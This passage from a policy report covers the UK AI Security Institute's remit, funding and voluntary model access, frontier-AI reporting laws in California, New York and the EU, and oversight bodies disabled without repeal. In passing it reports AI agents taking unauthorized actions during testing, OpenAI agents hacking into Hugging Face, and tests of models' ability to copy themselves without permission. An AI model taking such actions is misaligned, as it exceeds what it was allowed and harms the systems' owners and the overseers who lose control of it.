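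Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a new team and a list of excluded subjects. In his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had. This is mostly true, but bias was also part of the original remit, though never the main part. When Sunak launched the institute, his government said it would examine risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

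In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle named two programs that would deal with bias instead: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance (methods of checking that AI systems are safe to adopt). He did not name anyone who would test frontier models for bias.

#### How critics read it

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies, feared that "under the banner of security" the government would examine military AI superficially and approve it before it was ready. She called for independent evaluation that industry partnerships could not influence.

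Her concern had some basis. On the day it renamed the institute, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. Another unit negotiated the agreement, but it gave ministers an interest in the success of a company whose models the institute tests.

Senior figures have since taken jobs at Anthropic too. Sunak became a senior adviser to the company, and the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had acted in office with the job in mind. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a role there while continuing to chair ARIA, a public research funding agency. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. None of this shows that the institute softened a finding, and it has published unwelcome results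 about Anthropic's models.

The timing suggests that the new name may have been partly a gesture to Washington. Three days before the renaming, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, and the US center dropped "safety" from its own name that June. Kyle's letter and statement do not mention the Trump administration, so this remains a guess. If he hoped to secure American cooperation, the benefit did not last, because the White House obstructed the institute's testing in September 2026.

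### Did the work change?

Loss of control is the best test of Kyle's promise, because a government that cared only about criminals and hostile states might have dropped the issue. Kyle said he would not drop it, and warned Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

The institute continued its safety work after the 2024 change of government. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In August 2026 its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorized actions in the laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT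 reports*.

The institute's security work also grew. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability later prompted Trump's order on pre-release review. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, both the British and American governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release in June.

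The institute also continued some work on social questions. In 2025 its researchers published a study in which about 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with chatbots, to measure how much the chatbots changed their views. The promise that the work would not change therefore held for loss of control and, to some extent, for misinformation, but not for bias, which the government explicitly removed from the remit.

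The institute issued its starkest warning in November 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), de Zoete and Burnikell, the institute's director and director of research, described how AI companies were using AI to build their next models. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham repeated their conclusion to a committee of MPs the next day.

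### Money and staff

After the initial £100 million, the institute's funding settled at about £66 million a year, the figure on its website. That is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound.

The institute had roughly 30 technical researchers in May 2024, shortly before the election. By October 2026 it had more than a hundred technical experts, according to AI minister Kanishka Narayan's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Most of the growth in staff therefore took place under Labour.

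Parliament votes money to departments, not to units inside them, so ministers can cut the institute's budget during the year and spend the money elsewhere in the department. MPs may not find out until the department publishes its accounts. The same arrangement made it easy for the Conservatives to found the institute quickly and for Labour to enlarge it.

### What its access to models rests on

The institute cannot require a developer to hand over a model, fix a flaw or delay a release. For closed models, it relies on voluntary cooperation. Developers have reason to cooperate because they get free testing by specialists and can tell customers that a government has examined the model. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, July 2026) says the institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to the Mythos models.

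That position weakened within weeks, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the institute. According to the Financial Times, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

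On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and another company to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the companies were American and the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Withholding models had at first looked like the other company's own decision, because OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release at about the same time.

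RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that Trump's June 2026 order had already envisaged the American government seeing models first. The institute could at best be one of the partners that see them next, however good its testers are.

British ministers lobbied against the restriction, and on 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access. When asked whether this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). By then, Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos 5.1 for six weeks, so the institute could no longer test it before release.

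Observers drew different lessons from the episode. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that any British AI strategy that relies on the institute for more than another two years "is unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding a worrying precedent. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

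McBride may be too pessimistic, since ministers recovered access within three weeks of the Politico report. The institute can also test open-weight models without permission once developers publish them, which makes Kyle's instruction to test models from every country more useful. But those tests happen after release, and the most capable models are closed.

A British law could only partly answer Newton-Rex's objection. It could require companies to submit a model before offering it in Britain and fine those that refused, but it could not make the US government allow the export. The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, would have covered the institute's British staff. An American company facing conflicting orders from London and Washington would probably obey Washington and release its model later in Britain, or not at all.

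### The promised AI law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That July, in the King's Speech setting out its plans for new laws, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation on these models, but it did not include an AI bill in the accompanying list of bills.

In November 2024, Kyle said a bill would follow within a year. It would make companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. Ministers then postponed the bill. Press reports in 2025 said first that they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration, and later that they planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

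The people responsible for the promise kept changing. Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle as technology secretary by April 2026, when she and Jarvis warned business leaders about AI-assisted hacking (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). Burnham became prime minister three months later and abolished both the post and the department. He gave responsibility for AI to Narayan, who now attends Cabinet.

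In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie urged Burnham to deliver the manifesto promise. He argued that the case for it in 2024 had relied heavily on hypothetical abilities, which Mythos had since made real. Supporters of delay can reply that the institute got access to most models without a law, and that it might lose American cooperation in a clash over binding rules. This argument became weaker when Mythos 5.1 was withheld, because the institute lost access even though Britain had no binding rules.

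In a letter of 4 September, Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, or was considering new statutory requirements. In his October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but he did not announce an AI bill. Instead, the government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Officials would study how to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from AI that escapes human control, and how to identify and report near misses.

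The only amendment the government had committed to by 30 November was narrower still. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, it would require a review of whether the bill's rules should cover government services. Neither set of plans would give the institute a statutory basis or a right to see a model.

Burnham has also proposed an international agreement for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of its principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. If countries wrote this principle into law, it would come closer to compulsory access than anything the British government has proposed at home, but the leaders' summit is not until November 2027.

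In his October speech, Narayan compared the present to 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectors because earlier child labor laws had achieved little without people to enforce them. The institute has the opposite problem, with more than a hundred experts but no right to inspect anything. Parliament gave the factory inspectors legal powers, including a right to enter mills.

### Why it has lasted without a statute

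The institute faced its second test when Burnham took office on 20 July 2026. The next day, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported the merger of the institute's parent department. On 22 July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) confirmed that other departments would take over the department's functions and that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) specified that the institute would sit in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of the old department.

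The move promoted the institute by placing it closer to the prime minister. But the announcements show that it had little protection. Burnham decided its future in less than a week, and a parliamentary committee did not take evidence on the reorganization until 15 September, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026).

Support from more than one party has helped the institute last, and so far no governing party has had a reason to treat it as its opponents' project. A Conservative government founded it and two Labour prime ministers kept it. Henry de Zoete, its current director, had advised Sunak on AI. In September 2026, Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, questioned Burnham in the Commons about the model that Anthropic had withheld, and Burnham invited MPs of all parties to join the government's discussions on AI (AJ Bell's *UK PM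 acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

Other parts of government also use the institute's work and would lose it if the institute closed. The Home Office and the Ministry of Defence rely on its research, and it is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond when AI agents cause serious incidents. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) includes the institute's finding that Mythos was substantially better at cyberattacks than any other model it had tested, alongside the ministers' warning to companies. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than the US center does.

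The institute's senior staff have held other government posts. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September 2026, when she became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These connections give the institute powerful defenders but also tie it closely to the government in office.

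Cavanaugh and Singer suggest there is an economic reason to keep the institute, because a national AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 people has grown up around it. That link is doubtful, because the government had already counted about as many people in the industry in 2024, when the institute was a year old.

### What a hostile government could do in a week

A prime minister who opposed the institute could act as quickly as Burnham did. Without passing a law, the government could:

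- announce that the institute will close or merge with another body
- replace the director
- stop pre-release testing and withdraw from agreements with developers
- freeze hiring, new grants and publications

Some parts of closing the institute would take longer. Permanent civil servants have employment rights, so dismissing them could take months, and researchers with signed grants could hold the government to its contracts. Partner departments might try to take over some of the testing teams. But many of the specialists could earn more at AI companies and would probably start leaving as soon as the government announced the closure.

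The government could also keep the institute open but tell it to report only to ministers. No law requires the institute to publish its results or report them to Parliament, and committees already have trouble getting its attention. In September 2026, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request to meet, then offered a date when MPs would be away. The public saw the institute's November warning about losing control of AI because Burnham asked for it to be published, and another prime minister could have kept it private.

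## Reporting duties written into law in California, New York and the European Union

The US government has had no reporting requirement for very large AI models since January 2025, but two states and the European Union have written similar duties into law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. All three were still law in December 2026, although Trump had told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and the EU had postponed other parts of its Act.

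| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | More than 10^25 operations for the strictest duties |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Routine reports | Every three months, on risks from internal use | Same | Notice of each model above the threshold, within two weeks |
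| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

### California's SB 53

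Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described SB 53 as the first US law on frontier AI safety.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as the revoked federal requirement, and counts any later fine-tuning toward the total. Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

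Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties:

- They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it.
- When they release a model, they must summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.
- Every three months they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally. They can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable.

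Only these large developers face civil penalties, and only the state attorney general can sue for them.

SB 53 makes it harder for a company to lower its standards unnoticed. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. But the developer sets its own risk thresholds and the law sets no minimum test score, so a company can still loosen its standards if it publicly explains why. The law also doesn't require a common test, so results from different years may not be comparable.

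The legislature also narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology will instead send the legislature recommended updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Officials therefore cannot raise or lower the 10^26 threshold on their own, even if better methods make dangerous models much cheaper to train.

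#### What counts as an incident

The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if someone is killed or hurt, or if the harm meets the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its own developer also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

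California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. In August, OpenAI also said that the state's framework should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

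Newsom responded in September with an order to state agencies. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

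The September order is the newest and strictest part of California's policy, but also the easiest to undo, at least until agencies turn it into final rules or lawmakers codify it. Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, and his successor could withdraw the order without a vote, much as Trump revoked Biden's. SB 53 will stay in force unless the legislature changes it.

#### What the public can see so far

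SB 53 exempts incident reports and the summaries on internal use from California's public records law, so nobody outside the state government can yet tell how many incident reports have been filed. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized totals each year, beginning in 2027.

The frameworks are public, so outsiders can compare them with what companies do. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied the accusation. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined.

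Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. New York has already copied much of the law's text, and Illinois has passed its own frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes that the legislature would pass the following year. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from Wiley Rein. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the entire original text before any of it had taken effect.

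The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have let the attorney general read developers' unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the final version, developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers.

The thresholds, frameworks and release reports match California's, often word for word. The main differences make New York's law stricter:

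- The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours. It runs from the moment the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.
- A large developer that wants to replace the three-month schedule needs the office's agreement.
- A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. If the company is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it.
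- The office can write regulations that require further reports.

The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file the statement. It must also publish a list of the developers that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* page, so outsiders will be able to notice if a company is missing.

Large developers pay the office's costs under a formula that the department sets, which protects the office from some of the budget pressure that limits the US center. The power to write regulations lets New York respond to new risks faster than California can, but it is less secure because a later head of the department could repeal the regulations or stop adding to them. The core duties would remain because they are in the statute.

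New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and said that hiring was under way (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The office and the unit will both be new and small when the first reports arrive.

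### The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models

The EU AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

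This threshold is a tenth of the American figure, so it covers many more models. By May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions.

The Act does not set a number of days for reporting incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days for some other kinds of harm. Most leading American developers have signed the code, although Meta refused.

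The AI Office has stronger powers than any testing body in Britain or the United States. It can demand documents, require access to a model to run its own tests, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. A developer that refuses can be fined.

The duties on these models began on 2 August 2025, as the law firm Cooley notes, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026, the Commission had held its full powers for only four months, and some older models were still exempt.

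### What one developer owes

Suppose an American company earned $2 billion in 2025. On 1 April 2026 it starts a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations that takes 100 days, and on 1 October it releases the model in the United States and Europe. At a steady speed, the run passes the European threshold on day 5 and the American one on day 50. The company owes the following:

- European Union: It knows from the start that the run will pass 10^25 operations, so it must notify the Commission by 15 April at the latest. By 1 October it needs the documentation, the summary of training data, and the results of its risk tests.
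- California: It must already have a published framework and send summaries about internal use every three months. By 1 October it must publish its report on the model. It does not have to tell the state that training has begun.
- New York: It owes nothing in 2026. By 1 January 2027 it must register and publish a framework, and the three-month summaries follow. It need not publish a report on this model unless it substantially modifies it.
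- US federal government: It owes no report. It can offer the model for up to 30 days of review under Trump's June 2026 order, or let the US center test it under a voluntary agreement.

If the company discovers a critical safety incident on 10 January 2027, it must report the incident to New York by 13 January and to California by 25 January. Either state may pass the report on to the federal government, which might otherwise not learn of the incident.

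The state laws do not fully replace the federal requirement. Neither requires developers to report planned training runs or owners of large computing clusters to report those clusters. Only the EU would learn about this model during training, and the European Commission has no duty to tell the US government.

The penalties differ even more than the deadlines. If the company sent none of its four summaries in a year, and courts treated each as a separate violation, it could owe up to $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. The European maximum for a company of this size is $60 million. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the European maximum would rise to $600 million, while the state maximums would stay the same. A large developer could easily afford the state penalties, so they deter violations mainly through the publicity of a lawsuit.

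### Federal attempts to override state laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", in the words of a legal article on Mondaq. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted.

Trump could not cancel the state laws himself. Under the US Constitution, federal statutes override conflicting state laws, and so do agency rules if Congress gave the agency the power to make them. An executive order can do so only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president the necessary authority, and no statute lets a president set aside state laws on AI safety. Trump's order therefore relied on indirect methods:

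- The attorney general was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to identify the most burdensome laws and deny some broadband funding to states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- Two White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress.

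#### How strong is the legal case?

The order suggested arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. SB 53 has a stronger connection to California than the pork law did, because several of the largest AI developers are based there.

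A free speech argument may be more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech, because it found that the state was probably compelling speech. A developer could make the same argument against having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. California could reply that test results and incident reports are closer to facts than to opinions, and that the confidential reports it requires do not force a company to say anything in public.

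The funding threat is also limited, because Congress sets the terms of federal grants. A state that lost money could argue that the broadband law did not allow the new condition. The Federal Communications Commission would face a similar objection, because Congress gave it authority over communications and has never clearly extended that authority to AI models.

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An administration could try to use this exception to block some of the required disclosures by writing secrecy terms into its AI contracts. The exception covers only the conflicting duty and only the developer that signed, but using it does not require a vote in Congress.

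Both state laws also include a clause that gives some protection against changes in federal policy. It lets officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of the state duty. If the federal rule is later repealed or weakened, the officials must withdraw their acceptance, and the state duty applies again.

In November 2026, almost a year after Trump's order, neither state had scaled back its rules. California was adding to its own, and New York was registering developers.

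#### Pre-emption by Congress

Unlike the president, Congress can override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. The ban failed before California passed SB 53, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws, in a legislative framework that had no legal force of its own.

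On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its main concession to industry is a three-year pre-emption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The pre-emption clause covers state laws "related to AI development" (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026), which would probably include the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In return, the leading developers would face audits twice a year. The draft would also codify existing federal programs (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

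Supporters can argue that the government would learn more from one federal standard with regular audits than from several state laws under which developers mostly assess themselves. The federal draft is stronger on audits, since California dropped mandatory ones from its bill. Labor unions and consumer groups objected to the loss of state protections, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

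Three years of pre-emption would suspend the state laws without repealing them. If Congress let the clause expire, developers would owe reports to California and New York again, but each state's records would have a three-year gap. The federal audits could fill that gap only if they measured the same things and the states could see the results.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws. The draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

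### The EU's Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Cooley explains that the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready, and that businesses and member states had complained.

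The European Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June and the Council, which represents national governments, approved them on 29 June, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). They came into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the high-risk rules would have applied.

These were the main changes:

- The rules for high-risk systems used in areas such as employment and credit moved to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2028 as the new date for other high-risk systems, mainly AI built into regulated products.
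- Member states got until August 2027 to set up sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision.
- Companies whose systems were on the market before August 2026 got until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content. Two new prohibitions took effect the same day, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.
- The AI Office's role grew. It now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both, with exceptions for areas such as policing and banking, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains.

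The duties on general-purpose models did not change, according to Heuking, perhaps partly because they already applied. Companies had built the necessary processes, and a delay would have rewarded those that had not. The high-risk rules were easier to postpone because nobody had to follow them yet.

The delay was reasonable because a company cannot easily prove that it complies with a standard that does not exist. But companies also learned from it that a statutory deadline can move if enough of them are unprepared. Anyone harmed by a high-risk system during the delay will have fewer protections than the original Act would have provided.

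### How long each change took

Trump needed one day to revoke Executive Order 14110. The attempts to change the statutes took much longer, and some have so far failed.

| Attempt | Began | Outcome by 5 December 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | 20 January 2025 | Revoked | 1 day |
| New York's rewriting of the RAISE Act | 6 January 2026 | In law on 27 March 2026 | 80 days |
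| EU Digital Omnibus | 19 November 2025 | In force on 27 July 2026 | 250 days |
| Pre-emption in the Great American AI Act | 4 June 2026 | Not passed | 6 months so far |
| Trump's order against state AI laws | 11 December 2025 | Both state laws still stand | Almost 12 months so far |
| Pre-emption by Congress in any form | May 2025 | Not passed | Almost 19 months so far |

The two successful attempts had broad support among the people who had to vote. Hochul and the legislature had agreed on the changes to the RAISE Act before she signed it, and most EU governments wanted more time for the high-risk rules. The change in New York took 80 days, which shows that a statute does little to delay a change that the governor and both chambers want. The pre-emption bills have taken longest because Congress is divided over them.

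The slower legislative process also delays new duties. Commerce sent its survey to AI developers 88 days after Biden signed his order. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and developers will not have to report to the state until January 2027.

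## Public bodies created by law and then disabled without repeal

Opponents of a statutory body can stop its work without repealing the law that created it, by withholding its money, removing its members or telling its staff to stay at home. US officials have used each of these methods on bodies outside AI, with different results in court.

| Body | Legal basis | What stopped or slowed it | What the legal basis still provided |
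|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Statute, 1972 | Congress ended its funding in 1995 | A legal shell that a new appropriation could refill |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Statute, 2004 | Trump removed members in January 2025, leaving too few to act | Grounds for the members to sue, and seats for a later president to fill |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Statute, 2010 | Stop-work orders, planned layoffs and a refusal to request money | Duties and funding that courts enforced |
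| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order, 2021 | Its department dismissed the members in January 2025 | Seats to fill, but nothing to enforce in court |

### The Office of Technology Assessment: a law without money

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get its own advice on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. OTA produced about 750 reports and papers on subjects such as nuclear war and acid rain.

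Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own budget before they cut other programs. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself. Critics said its reports often arrived too late to help with a vote and that other bodies could do the same work. Some conservatives also remembered a 1984 paper that cast doubt on Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defense in space. Supporters won a House vote to keep a smaller version, but the final spending law provided only about $3.6 million to close the office, which shut on 29 September 1995.

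Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so the office has remained authorized but unfunded for 31 years. No court could have restored its funding, because the Constitution leaves spending decisions to Congress.

Opponents of a public body need votes to repeal the law that created it, but its supporters need votes every year to fund it, and opponents who control just one chamber can block the money. In practice, the parties trade such funding within large spending bills, so a small body with few determined defenders is especially vulnerable.

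The surviving law makes OTA easy to revive in principle, and members of Congress have tried several times by amending the yearly spending bill. In 2018 the House voted 217 to 195 against providing $2.5 million. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee, by then under Democratic control, approved $6 million, but the final law left the money out. The $6 million was little more than a quarter of OTA's 1995 budget, before adjusting for inflation.

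By then other organizations were doing parts of OTA's work. GAO expanded its own technology assessment team in 2019, and the National Academy of Public Administration, in a review for Congress, recommended strengthening existing agencies instead of reopening OTA. If an AI testing body lost its funding for several years, its specialists could likewise leave and other organizations could take over parts of its work.

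### The privacy board: too few members to act

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews how federal counterterrorism programs affect privacy and advises the president and Congress. According to The Record, Congress designed it as a bipartisan board of five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms to six-year terms. The board needs a quorum of three members to act.

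On 21 January 2025 a White House official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. Neither resigned, and Trump removed both, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The chair was already due to leave, so only one member, a Republican, remained.

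According to The Record, the board could not open or close projects without a quorum, but its staff could continue those it had already approved. If an AI testing body had the same rule, its staff could probably finish testing one model but not start on the next.

Losing a quorum can delay an agency's technical standards, as happened at the Election Assistance Commission, which Congress set up in 2002 to help states run elections. The commission needs three votes to act and had too few members from late 2010 until January 2015. It published draft changes to its voting machine guidelines in 2009 but did not adopt them until March 2015. AI tests can become outdated much faster than voting machines.

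In July 2026 Trump removed all the members of the Election Assistance Commission (Blacksberg, 2026, *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*). Career staff can continue day-to-day operations, but the vacancies could affect decisions on voting technology and standards, according to *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

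#### The lawsuit over the removals

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025. The privacy board's statute does not explicitly limit the president's power to remove members, but Judge Reggie Walton ruled on 21 May that Congress had implied a limit when it made the board independent. He ordered the government to reinstate both members, which gave the board a quorum again.

Walton's order lasted 41 days before three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended it while the government appealed, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). They reasoned that Congress must restrict removals in "very clear and explicit language". Courts have sometimes inferred a restriction for bodies that decide cases, but the privacy board only analyzes and advises. The two members argued that their removal would stop the board from performing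 its duties. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about other agencies and had still suspended orders reinstating those agencies' members.

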